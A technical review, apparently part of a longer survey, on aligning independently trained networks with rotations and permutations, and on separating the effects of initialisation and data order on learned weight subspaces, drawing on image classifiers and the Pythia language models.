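Suppose a network has a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and each of the ten units in the next layer takes input from a different one of them with a weight of 1. Shuffling the 512 units at random and reordering the next layer's columns to match doesn't change the network's output for any input. But it moves the next layer's ten nonzero columns to random positions, and on average only 10 × 10/512, or about 0.2, of them land in one of the original ten positions. The held-out variance capture at k = 10 is therefore 2.0% on average, which is the chance level k/d. Undoing the shuffle raises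 it to 100%.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three seeds and recorded the 512 features that feed the final layer. Across images, feature j in one run had an average correlation of 0.005 with feature j in another. After a rotation fitted on half of the test images, the average correlation on the other half was 0.902.

### Fitting a rotation to activations

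Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the activations of the same hidden layer in runs 1 and 2 for an input x. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection R that brings Rh₁(x) as close as possible to h₂(x), summed over a set of inputs that both networks receive. R preserves lengths, so the squared error is

Σ‖Rh₁ − h₂‖² = Σ‖h₁‖² + Σ‖h₂‖² − 2 Σ h₂ᵀRh₁.

Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximises Σ h₂ᵀRh₁. Let M = Σ h₂h₁ᵀ, with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. The sum then equals tr(S UᵀRV). The matrix UᵀRV is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the sum can be no larger than the total of the singular values. It reaches that total when UᵀRV is the identity, which gives

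R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose two inputs produce the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in run 1, and (0, 2) and (1, 0) in run 2. M then has rows (0, 1) and (4, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Setting both singular values to 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two units and aligns the runs exactly.

The same R converts the next layer's weights. A unit with weights w₂ in run 2 computes w₂·h₂, which is approximately w₂·Rh₁, or (Rᵀw₂)·h₁. In run 1's coordinates, the unit therefore reads from the direction Rᵀw₂. For the whole weight matrix, this means replacing W₂ with W₂R before stacking. The full procedure is:

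1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations that the weights multiply.
2. Compute M, its singular value decomposition and R = UVᵀ.
3. Check the alignment error on inputs that played no part in the fit.
4. Replace W₂ with W₂R, then stack it with W₁.

With more than two runs, each run needs its own rotation to align it with the same reference run. In a convolutional layer, the rotation mixes channels and is the same at every position in the filter's grid.

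*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that a Procrustes fit also leaves part of R undetermined if the activations do not use every direction. If the inputs activate only 100 of 512 directions, M has at most 100 nonzero singular values, and R is arbitrary on the other 412, so it rotates any weights in those directions arbitrarily. With plain gradient descent, the learned part of the weights is a sum of the layer's training inputs, so it lies mostly in directions where R is determined if the inputs for the fit resemble the training data. What remains of the initial weights also has components in the other directions, and R does not align those reliably.

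Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through matrices such as the query, key and value matrices, so rotating the stream changes nothing if those matrices rotate with it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) identifies the normalisation before these matrices as the only obstacle. The common RMS normalisation divides the stream by its length, which a rotation preserves, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before aligning removes this obstacle.

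### Rotations, permutations and looser maps

Hidden layers can also be aligned with a permutation instead of a rotation. A permutation pairs each unit in one run with a single unit in the other, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this algorithm to align many runs at once, for networks with a single hidden layer of 256 or 1,024 units. It represents each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, matches every run to the average of all runs, recomputes the average and repeats. With only one hidden layer, these weights connect to the same inputs and classes in every run, so the method doesn't need activations.

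| Map | Free parameters for 512 units | Effect on a ReLU network's function | Effect on the next layer's singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | None, only a choice of order | None | None |
| Rotation or reflection | 130,816 | Usually changes it | None |
| Any invertible linear map | 262,144 | Usually changes it | Changes them |

Most rotations change a ReLU network's function, so they are unsuitable for merging two networks. They can still be used to compare weights, because the comparison doesn't require running the rotated network.

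A permutation can't align two runs that cover the same directions with different units, as in the earlier example where the best match had a cosine of 0.71. Widening the layers helps only slowly. If each run draws n units at random from a d-dimensional set of directions, the distance from a unit in one run to the nearest unit in the other shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many units.

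General linear maps are too flexible. Stretching one direction tenfold multiplies its squared weights by 100, so the map itself can concentrate a layer's variance in that direction. This flexibility may also be unnecessary. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which rotations aligned the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as general linear maps did.

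A flexible map can make unrelated networks appear to agree when there is too little data. With 512 units and 512 independent examples, some linear map reproduces any set of activations exactly. A rotation has less freedom, but it also overfits. The score after alignment is Σ h₂ᵀRh₁ divided by √(Σ‖h₁‖² Σ‖h₂‖²). If the activations of both runs are unrelated random noise and the number of examples m is much larger than the number of units d, this score is about 0.85√(d/m) on the examples used for the fit and about zero on new examples. For 512 units, the score on the fitted examples is about 0.27 with 5,000 examples and 0.09 with 50,000.

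The error has to be measured on new inputs, because a looser map can never do worse than a stricter one on the data used to fit it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compares permutations, rotations and linear maps on three kinds of model, including the language model Pythia-160M, but reports all its errors in-sample. A ranking based on those errors partly reflects how flexible each map is.

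The average activation can also inflate the fit. ReLU activations have positive averages, so two runs can look well aligned because R maps one average onto the other. Subtracting each unit's average before fitting R avoids this.

R has to be fitted to the activations before the weights are compared, because fitting it to the weights would make the comparison circular. If V₁ and V₂ contain all the right singular directions of W₁ and W₂, then W₂V₂V₁ᵀ has exactly the right singular directions of W₁, whatever the two networks learned.

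### Neurons as random draws: the rainbow model

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose a reason why rotations align independently trained networks. In their rainbow model, each neuron's weight vector is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same in every run, so two runs contain different neurons but their weights are distributed similarly.

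In a single layer, the dot product between the activations for two inputs, divided by the number of neurons, is an average over random neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. Two wide layers therefore have nearly the same dot products for all pairs of inputs. Dot products determine lengths and angles, so the activation vectors of one layer must be approximately a rotation of the other's.

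The next layer receives these rotated activations. Under the model's assumptions, the layer's weight distribution rotates with them, and its neurons are independent given the earlier layers. If C₁ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's weights in run 1 (WᵀW divided by the number of neurons), the corresponding matrix in run 2 is about RC₁Rᵀ. After alignment, the two runs therefore have about the same covariance, even if no individual neuron appears in both. The same argument applies to each later layer.

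Guth and colleagues prove that the mean squared alignment error of a single random layer with n neurons is at most a constant times n^(−η), with η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1)). The variance of the activations' mth principal component is proportional to m^(−α), so a larger α means the variance falls faster. Unlike the corresponding bound for permutations, this rate does not depend on the number of inputs, but it can be very slow. With α = 2, η is 1/6, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many neurons. In their trained networks α was close to 1, where the bound hardly falls as n grows.

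The measured errors still fell. Most of the experiments used scattering networks, which are image classifiers whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training only determines how to combine channels. Guth and colleagues varied the width of all layers over a 64-fold range, fitted each rotation on training images and measured the error on test images.

| What they compared | Network and data | Result |
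|---|---|---|
| Aligned activations | Scattering network with seven hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Error fell with width in every layer |
| Aligned activations | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Error fell in most layers but stayed near 100% in the last few |
| Aligned weight covariances | Scattering network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Distance from the covariance of very wide networks fell as a power of width |
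| Accuracy after replacing learned weights with random draws | Scattering network with seven hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 85%, or 89% with a retrained final layer, against 92% for the trained network |

Predicting zero for every activation would give an error of 100%, so the last layers of the ResNet had not converged at the widths tested. The covariance result is the most relevant to stacking. In layers of width 128, networks with different initial weights shared the leading eigenvectors of their aligned covariances. Projecting the weights onto about 30 of these directions left accuracy almost unchanged.

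Guth and colleagues estimated each layer's weight covariance from a trained network, drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and rotated them to fit the layers already drawn. At the largest width, the new networks kept most of the trained network's accuracy, although their individual neurons were random. So for these networks, the weight covariances contain most of what the trained network learned.

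Guth and colleagues followed each neuron in the seven-layer network during training and found that training mainly stretched the weights along the leading directions of the final covariance. The neurons kept nearly the same positions relative to each other as at the start. Together they learned a common covariance, while the differences between them came from the initial weights.

However, the agreement between aligned covariances can be partly explained more simply. Guth and colleagues also projected the weights onto the principal components of the layer's input activations, computed without labels. These components captured nearly as much of the weights' variance as the best possible basis did, especially in early layers. Alignment matches the high-variance activation directions of two runs, so weights that lie mostly along those directions will agree too. For aligned hidden layers, the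 chance level should therefore come from random subspaces that follow the covariance of the inputs, as described earlier, and not from random rotations.

The Gaussian version of the model also worked less well as networks became narrower, and it was inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at practical widths. A single Gaussian cannot reproduce how the spatial filters of ordinary convolutional networks respond to particular orientations and frequencies. Guth and colleagues checked that covariances rotate as the model predicts, but they did not check whether the full weight distributions do. They also leave open whether gradient descent preserves the assumed relation between layers.

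### VGG weights with and without alignment

Guth and Ménard used the same alignment to compare the weights of VGG networks, a plain type of convolutional classifier. They first looked at spatial filters, which need no alignment because a filter's top left corner is the same position in every run. In a network with 7-by-7 filters, a few smooth patterns dominated the covariance of the 49 filter weights in every layer after the first. Similar patterns appeared with smaller filters, with three image datasets and with random labels. Some patterns with close eigenvalues swapped ranks.

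They then froze the spatial filters at these patterns, so that the networks learned only how to combine channels. For two such networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights, the leading eigenvectors of the weights matched without alignment in the first layer, but only after alignment in the second. Almost all of the accuracy came from the range of eigenvectors in which Guth and Ménard could detect a match.

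Two networks trained on a larger dataset, ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, also had very similar eigenvectors despite starting from different initial weights. Guth and Ménard treat this pair's similarity as the highest one can expect between networks trained on different datasets. The only difference they name within the pair is the initialisation, and they do not state whether the data order was the same.

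Networks trained on different datasets also had similar early layers, even when the datasets were two subsets of ImageNet with no classes in common. The similarity decreased with depth, as one would expect if later layers specialise in particular classes. Random labels had a much larger effect, and networks trained on them had a similarity of only about 0.2 to networks trained on true labels, on the normalised scale described earlier. Networks trained on random labels remained highly similar to each other up to the fifth layer, even when their labels differed.

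The images were the same in both cases, so the labels must affect which directions are strongest in the weights. This is evidence that the input images don't explain all of the agreement. The hidden activations still could, because they also change with the labels.

### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Kaushik and colleagues claim more broadly that the subspace shared by networks of one architecture is largely independent of their initial weights, data and task. They test this by rebuilding each model from its projection onto the shared directions, plus the mean they subtracted beforehand. Their algorithm takes "aligned" weights as input but has no step that aligns hidden units, so the meaning of the results depends on whether the models already shared coordinates.

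| Models | Common starting weights? | Result after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B | Yes, one base model | 16 or fewer directions held most of the variance |
| About 500 vision transformers | For many, apparently | 94.1% accuracy against 94.4% originally |
| Five further vision transformers, not in the stack | Not established | 87.8% against 91.3% |
| Five ResNet-50 classifiers | Some fine-tuned, some trained from scratch | 87.58% against 90.89% |
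| Nine ResNet-50 classifiers, target model left out | No, all trained from scratch | 77.91% against 81.00% |

The nine ResNet-50 classifiers, at the 80% threshold from the earlier table, are the best evidence that a shared parent does not explain everything. But each row in that analysis is a single filter grid, so the directions are spatial patterns, like those Guth and Ménard found in almost every setting. Comparing these patterns requires no alignment, but it leaves out how a layer combines its channels, so the 77.91% is evidence of shared spatial filters and not of a shared subspace of hidden units.

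For the vision transformers, Kaushik and colleagues kept 16 directions per layer and excluded the first and last layers. How much those directions have to describe depends on the mean that the algorithm adds back. Their experiments use two versions of the algorithm. The simplest adds back a single average row, as noted earlier, while the version that compresses both axes of a weight matrix adds back an entire average matrix. For fine-tuned copies of one parent, that matrix is close to the parent's own weights, so the 16 directions only have to describe what fine-tuning changed. High accuracy would then be unsurprising and would not show that independent runs converge.

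Mistral adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse than adapters rebuilt from the leading ones. This shows that the leading directions matter for the adapters' tasks, but all the adapters modify the same base model, so they share the same coordinates from the start.

The models in each collection were trained for different tasks or on different data, so none of these comparisons varies only the seed. Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate single factors to future work. Agreement across tasks would be more impressive than agreement across seeds, but without a seed-only comparison we cannot tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the data and how much from random variation between runs.

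Kaushik and colleagues call their theory conditional motivation. It concerns the functions that networks compute, and it applies to weights only when models stay close enough to shared pretrained weights for a linear approximation to hold. They list three ways their algorithm departs from that setting. It treats each axis of the weights separately, it subtracts a different kind of mean, and they apply it to several collections of models trained from scratch, without shared starting weights.

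### One rotation between language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studies nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model with a 512-coordinate residual stream. Each run's seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one run and applied it to the others, before and after a Procrustes rotation. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to activation variance, so predicting the average activation scores 0 and anything worse is negative.

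| Measure across Pythia-70m seeds | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, average at each site | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation between a latent's activity in two runs, average at each site | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The jump in explained variance shows that the runs use different coordinates and that a rotation corrects most of the mismatch. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the jump. McCann's Pythia dataset had 65,536 tokens, and if the fit used all of them, the formula above gives a chance score of only about 0.08.

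Explained variance is a poor guide to individual features, though. McCann also trained a 104,000-parameter transformer on a bracket-matching task, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that aligns only the means and covariances of two runs could therefore score almost as well as one that aligns their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data with known features, sparse autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The correlations in the table are a better guide, and they suggest that at most about half of the latents behave similarly in two runs after rotation.

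McCann also claims that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random (Haar-distributed) ones. The first evidence is that the average distance between R and the identity matrix was 31.99, against an expected 32.00. But the square of this distance is 2d − 2tr(R), so any rotation whose diagonal entries sum to about zero gives the same result. For example, a permutation that moves every unit is also 32.00 from the identity.

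The second is that the eigenvalues of R were spread evenly around the unit circle, as they are for random rotations. A cyclic shift, which moves each of the 512 coordinates one place along, would also pass this test. McCann ruled out permutations separately, since the closest one was 29.6 away from R, but other structured rotations could still pass all three tests. Part of R may also look random because the activations barely use some directions, so noise determines the fit there. In a summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to examine the Haar claim most closely.

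If the runs differ only in their coordinates, a single rotation should align them at every layer, because all layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of seven sites. A more direct test would be to apply the rotation from one site to the activations at another and check whether it still aligns the runs.

The claim about random rotations is also hard to reconcile with another of McCann's results. Decoder directions from sparse autoencoders trained separately on each run matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation. If the runs had the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, the same feature would point in unrelated directions in different runs. The best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16. McCann takes the high cosines as a sign that decoder directions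 agree while encoders read from a rotated frame. But each autoencoder's encoder and decoder work on the activations of the same run, so rotating those activations should rotate both.

A shared initialisation of the autoencoders would explain the contradiction. Suppose every autoencoder started with the same random decoder directions, and training moved each direction by about 16 degrees, independently in each run. Each direction would have a cosine of 0.96 with its starting value, and matching directions in two runs would have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, even if the models had no features in common. McCann does not state whether the autoencoders used the same seed. Autoencoders can be trained with nearly fixed decoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does this deliberately in two baselines, keeping decoder directions at or near their random starting values.

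Comparing McCann's match rate with Paulo and Belrose's also points towards a shared start. Paulo and Belrose found a match rate of about 30% within a single network, using autoencoders with different initial weights, whereas McCann found matches for at least 99% of latents in the middle layers of different networks. The figures are not directly comparable, because the autoencoders differ greatly in size and McCann counts any cosine above 0.5 as a match. But it would still be odd for latents to recur more reliably across networks than within one.

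Two checks could resolve this without training another language model. The first is to compare latents with the same index in the two autoencoders. If latent 17 in one usually matches latent 17 in the other, and likewise for other indices, the shared numbering can only come from a shared initialization. The second is to retrain the autoencoders with different seeds, which would show how much of the 0.9 remains. If the features recur in rotated coordinates, the new decoder directions should match poorly before multiplication by R and well after it.

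## Separating the effect of initialisation from that of data order

When one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, as in McCann's nine Pythia runs, we cannot tell which of the two made the subspaces differ between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues held the data order fixed, so they did not test the effect of changing it.

Giving each source of randomness its own seed and random number generator separates their effects. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation. When only the order seed changed, the network saw the same cropped and flipped images in a different sequence. A shared generator could not guarantee this, because initialisation and shuffling would draw from the same list of random numbers. A wider layer would use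 more of them during initialisation and so change the shuffling that follows.

In language models, changing the data order can also change the training examples. The software used in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a different shuffle produces different sequences. The paper uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order".

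### Four initialisations by four data orders

Training a network with every combination of four sets of initial weights and four data orders gives 16 runs, which form 120 pairs. Each initialisation appears in four runs, or six pairs, so 24 pairs share only their initialisation. Another 24 share only their data order, and the remaining 72 share neither. Each pair's score is its held-out variance capture, normalised so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1, then averaged over both directions. Comparing the mean scores of the three groups separates the effect of initialisation from that of data order.

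A few identical reruns show how much variation comes from the hardware. Repeating four runs, chosen so that each initialisation and each order appears once, adds four pairs that share both seeds. If the software is deterministic, the weights in each pair should match exactly, and any difference points to a bug.

The scores below are invented to show how to read the possible results.

| Identical reruns | Same initialisation | Same order | Neither | Interpretation |
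|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The data and architecture determine most of the subspace |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The initial weights affect the subspace, or some of their noise remains |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | The data order affects the subspace |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Changing either one is enough to cause all the variation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hardware noise is enough to cause all the variation |

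Only the reruns distinguish the last two rows. In the fourth row, initialisation and data order both matter, because each combination of the two leads to its own result, and fixing only one of them preserves none of that result.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found this kind of dependence in the performance of small transformers. They trained 278 of them on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying the initial weights and data order together. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles, using examples that never mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. Accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. When they crossed the initialisations and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how well its initialisation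 did with other orders, or its order with other initialisations.

The cause seems to lie in the hidden activations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the activations of one of the best, the poor models' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. Training a poor model to copy the good model's outputs did not help. Yang and Park did not compare the models' weight subspaces.

For hidden layers, every pair needs the same alignment procedure, including pairs with a common initialisation. Units in those pairs may still be in roughly the same positions, which would raise their scores if only the other pairs were aligned. Error bars should come from leaving out one whole initialisation or one whole data order at a time. The loss curves are also worth checking, since a single failed run affects 15 of the 120 pairs. Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues analysed had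 sudden spikes in their loss and unusually low accuracy.

### Shared noise from the starting weights

Runs with the same initialisation can look alike even if they learned nothing in common, because some of their initial weights may survive training. The extreme case is a pair of untrained networks. In the earlier example of random weights with 512 units and 512 inputs, two copies of the same initialisation would get a held-out score of 7.2%, compared with a chance level of 2.0%. The ceiling is also 7.2%, so their normalised score would be 1.

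Trained networks can have the same problem. Suppose a layer has one unit, and two runs start from the same weights, (3, 0, 0). Run A learns a weight on the second input and ends with (3, 1, 0), while run B learns a weight on the third and ends with (3, 0, 1). The direction of A's final weights captures 81% of B's squared weights, although the changes learned in the two runs are perpendicular. Subtracting the initial weights leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the share captured falls to zero.

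Comparing W_final − W_initial instead of W_final removes the shared starting weights, as it does for fine-tuned copies of one parent. This requires the weights from before the first training step. Van der Wal and colleagues released these for their runs, but many developers do not save them.

Subtracting the initial weights can mislead if training uses weight decay. In the example, if decay had shrunk the initial 3 to zero, the final weights would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the score would correctly be zero. Subtracting the initial weights would then give (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, 0, 1), and bring the score back to 81%. With plain gradient descent, the share of the initial weights that survives in directions without gradients is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, or 61% after 10,000 steps with the earlier values of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. Multiplying W_initial by this share before subtracting avoids the problem.

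Subtracting the initial weights also cannot remove their influence on learning. The gradient for a first layer depends on the weights of the layers above it, so two runs with the same initialisation and similar data take similar first steps. If their weight changes remain more alike than those of other pairs of runs, the initialisation has probably affected what they learned. In deeper layers, the inputs also change during training, so a column of W_initial and the same column of W_final may correspond to a unit whose role has changed.

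Runs with the same data order also have overlapping subspaces because they end training on the same minibatches. Each step adds a combination of the current examples to the first layer's weights, so the last minibatches leave similar traces in each run. Reducing the step size to nearly zero by the end of training keeps these traces small.

### Which initial differences survive

To find out which changes to the initial weights survive, Belrose and Scherlis treated the whole of training as a function f that turns initial weights θ₀ into final weights. For a small change ε,

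f(θ₀ + ε) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jε,

where J, the training Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. The SVD of J gives a set of directions for the initial weights, the directions they turn into, and the factor by which training stretches or shrinks each one.

Their digit classifier, with 4,810 parameters and one hidden layer of 64 units, was small enough to differentiate through all 25 passes over the data. The directions fell into three groups:

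| Directions in weight space | Singular values of J | Effect of training on a small change |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 ("chaotic") | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | Magnifies it |
| About 3,000 ("bulk") | Very close to 1 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| About 750 ("stable") | Below 1 | Partly cancels it |

In the bulk, the initial and final directions were nearly identical, so training preserved the size and direction of a change along one of them almost exactly. This held for changes of up to 1,000 in length along one representative bulk direction. Along the most magnified direction, the linear approximation failed for changes between 0.1 and 1.

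Belrose and Scherlis then changed the final weights by one unit along each direction and measured the effect on the network's predictions. Bulk directions had almost no effect on test images of digits, while chaotic and stable directions had a clear effect. On white noise, bulk directions had about as much effect as the others, and they had a substantial effect on digits with inverted colours. The surviving noise therefore has little effect on predictions for familiar data but can change how a network responds to very unfamiliar inputs.

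Learning took place almost entirely outside the bulk. When Belrose and Scherlis allowed the weights to change only within the bulk, training made no progress unless they allowed changes along about 4,000 directions. When they froze the bulk instead, the network learned about as well as usual.

The bulk subspaces of runs with different random initialisations overlapped much more than expected by chance. Belrose and Scherlis plot this overlap but don't give a number for it, and they don't state whether the data order also differed. The overlap is surprising because they did not align the hidden units. One possible explanation is that all the units are insensitive to the same input directions. The network has 64 inputs, so if all 64 units were insensitive to the same 47 directions, this would account for 64 × 47 = 3,008 directions in weight space, whatever the order of the units. It would also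 explain why the bulk depended much more on the images than on the labels.

This overlap concerns only the directions in which initial noise survives, so the networks could still have learned different things in the remaining directions. If two initialisations differ by a small ε, their changes during training differ by (J − I)ε, where I is the identity matrix. This difference is almost zero in the bulk, so subtraction removes the initial noise there, but not in the chaotic and stable directions.

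These experiments used very small networks. Belrose and Scherlis also analysed a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, where most singular values were again close to 1, but they could not compute its singular directions. They trained that network without weight decay; weight decay would have pushed those values below 1.

### When data order stops mattering

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how long training remains sensitive to data order. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and augmentation. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the copies linearly mode connected.

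When the copies separated at the start, only a small digit classifier passed this test. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But the networks became stable fairly early:

| Network and data | Share of training before the copies stayed connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
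| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Copies split off later in training also had less time to move apart. Frankle and colleagues ruled out this explanation for the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every copy for the full length after the split, which did not change the result.

Early in training, networks are sensitive to small changes in their weights even when data order is fixed, so an early sensitive period does not show that data order has a special effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical data order, augmentation and hardware behaviour, and slightly changed the weights of one. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large rise in error between the final networks. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in step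 size made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

Error can rise along the line between two networks even when they share a subspace. For example, reordering a network's hidden units leaves the first layer's subspace unchanged, but the straight line between the original and the reordered copy usually passes through networks that perform badly. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any reordering by matching units, but this did not reduce the rise in error. The networks whose error rose most also tended to have less similar activations, as measured by CKA. The networks therefore probably differ by more than a reordering, though networks with different units can still share a subspace.

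Connected networks can also differ in other ways. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer classifier identically for the first 50 of its 500 passes through the data, then let the sources of randomness vary. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when those sources varied from the beginning. Fifty passes is 10% of training, well beyond the 3% at which Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 became stable, although the two networks differed. Branching runs partway through training could show whether subspaces settle as early as linear connectivity, or continue to change as accuracy does.

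### Variation in accuracy

Accuracy differs between runs mostly because of chance in which test images each network gets wrong. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and found that accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar images was only 0.03 points. Runs that did unusually well on half of the test images did no better than average on the other half.

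The networks still made different predictions. After 128 passes through the data, two runs with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, and two runs that differed only because Jordan had multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 disagreed on 5.14%. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of performance was 0.03 points on similar photographs but 0.26 points on sketches. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that runs have learned the same directions.

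Studies disagree about whether initialisation or data order matters more. Jordan cites one study in which initialisation affected predictions more and another in which order did. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) combined three data orders with five initialisations. Initialisation and order affected accuracy about equally on data unlike the training set, and neither affected accuracy on similar data. Training length may explain part of the disagreement because, as noted earlier, initialisation and order have distinct effects only in short runs.

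### The PolyPythias runs

Language models are expensive to train repeatedly, so most researchers rely on public collections of runs. The largest that covers whole training histories is probably PolyPythias, which contains ten runs for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In these runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the batch composition. The collection includes six extra runs with 160 million parameters. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, a download page for the models, three "data-seed" runs vary only the data order and three "weight-seed" runs vary only the initial weights.

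The weight-seed runs do not do this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that they share both their initial weights and their data order with the original Pythia-160M, which makes them accidental reruns. Even so, their final weights were about as far from the original's as those of the data-seed runs. Differences in hardware or software were apparently enough to separate them, as in the last row of the table of possible results. But distance between weights does not measure subspace overlap, which could still be high.

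This mistake affects other studies. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the influence of different kinds of text may depend slightly more on data order than on initialisation. That comparison appears to use the faulty runs, and if so, it did not test initialisation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that a temporary error in how models handle repeated names appeared in all nine of the 160-million-parameter runs tested, including the three weight-seed runs. It is still reasonable to conclude that this error persists when the initialisation changes, because three of the other runs changed both the weights and the order. Comparing the weights saved at step 0 would quickly catch this kind of mistake.

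Tang and colleagues retrained two models with new initial weights and the original data order, which let them compare all the groups of a crossed experiment. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's seemingly unrelated output. A "teacher" model fine-tuned to prefer a certain animal generated number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them. Tang and colleagues counted the students that ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group.

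The table compares their results with the share of test images on which pairs of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed.

| What the two models shared | Disagreement between image classifiers | Students above every control |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and order | 10.5% | 97% |
| Initialisation only | 10.6% | 47% |
| Order only | 10.7% | 16% |
| Neither | 10.7% | 19% |

In the first row, the image classifiers were separate runs that differed only through hardware noise, while the teacher and student started as the same trained model. For the classifiers, the choice of which source to vary made almost no difference. The CKA similarity of their activations was also about the same for every source, apart from small differences in some layers. For the language models, sharing an initialisation helped much more than sharing a data order.

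That advantage may arise because models with the same initialisation learned more similar things, or only because they kept some of the same initial noise and unit positions. Tang and colleagues designed the test to show whether transfer occurs at all, so the percentages also depend on the training settings they tried. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, pairs with more in common had no consistent advantage.

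These studies separate the effects of initialisation and data order on accuracy, predictions, the transfer of preferences and the overall similarity of activations. None of them measured whether runs with the same initialisation or the same data order have more similar weight subspaces. Belrose and Scherlis compared subspaces across initialisations, but did not separate the effect of data order.

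### Drift during continued training

Representations can keep changing after performance has levelled off, which researchers call representational drift. This can happen in a linear autoencoder because its hidden units can rotate without changing the error. Minibatch noise keeps pushing the weights slightly away from the best solutions, and training pulls them back, but not always to the same one. Over many steps, the units can rotate a long way while the subspace they span stays nearly fixed.

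Van der Wal and colleagues found continued change in the Pythia models. At successive checkpoints, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the activations, and measured the principal angles between successive probes. After about 10,000 of 143,000 steps, probe accuracy was roughly constant for most tasks, except in the smallest models. The angle decreased from then on but was still around 20 degrees at the end. It roughly followed the step size, as expected if the training steps caused the movement. But some of the angle may come from randomness in training the probes, and all of these comparisons are within single runs.

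Drift can make two runs look different even if they reached equivalent solutions. A useful baseline is the similarity between each run's final subspace and its subspace at a somewhat earlier checkpoint. If this similarity score is 0.8 and runs with different data orders also score 0.8 with each other, the difference between the orders is no larger than the change within a single run, so there is little reason to attribute it to data order.

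## Sparse autoencoders: latents that change between seeds and subspaces that recur

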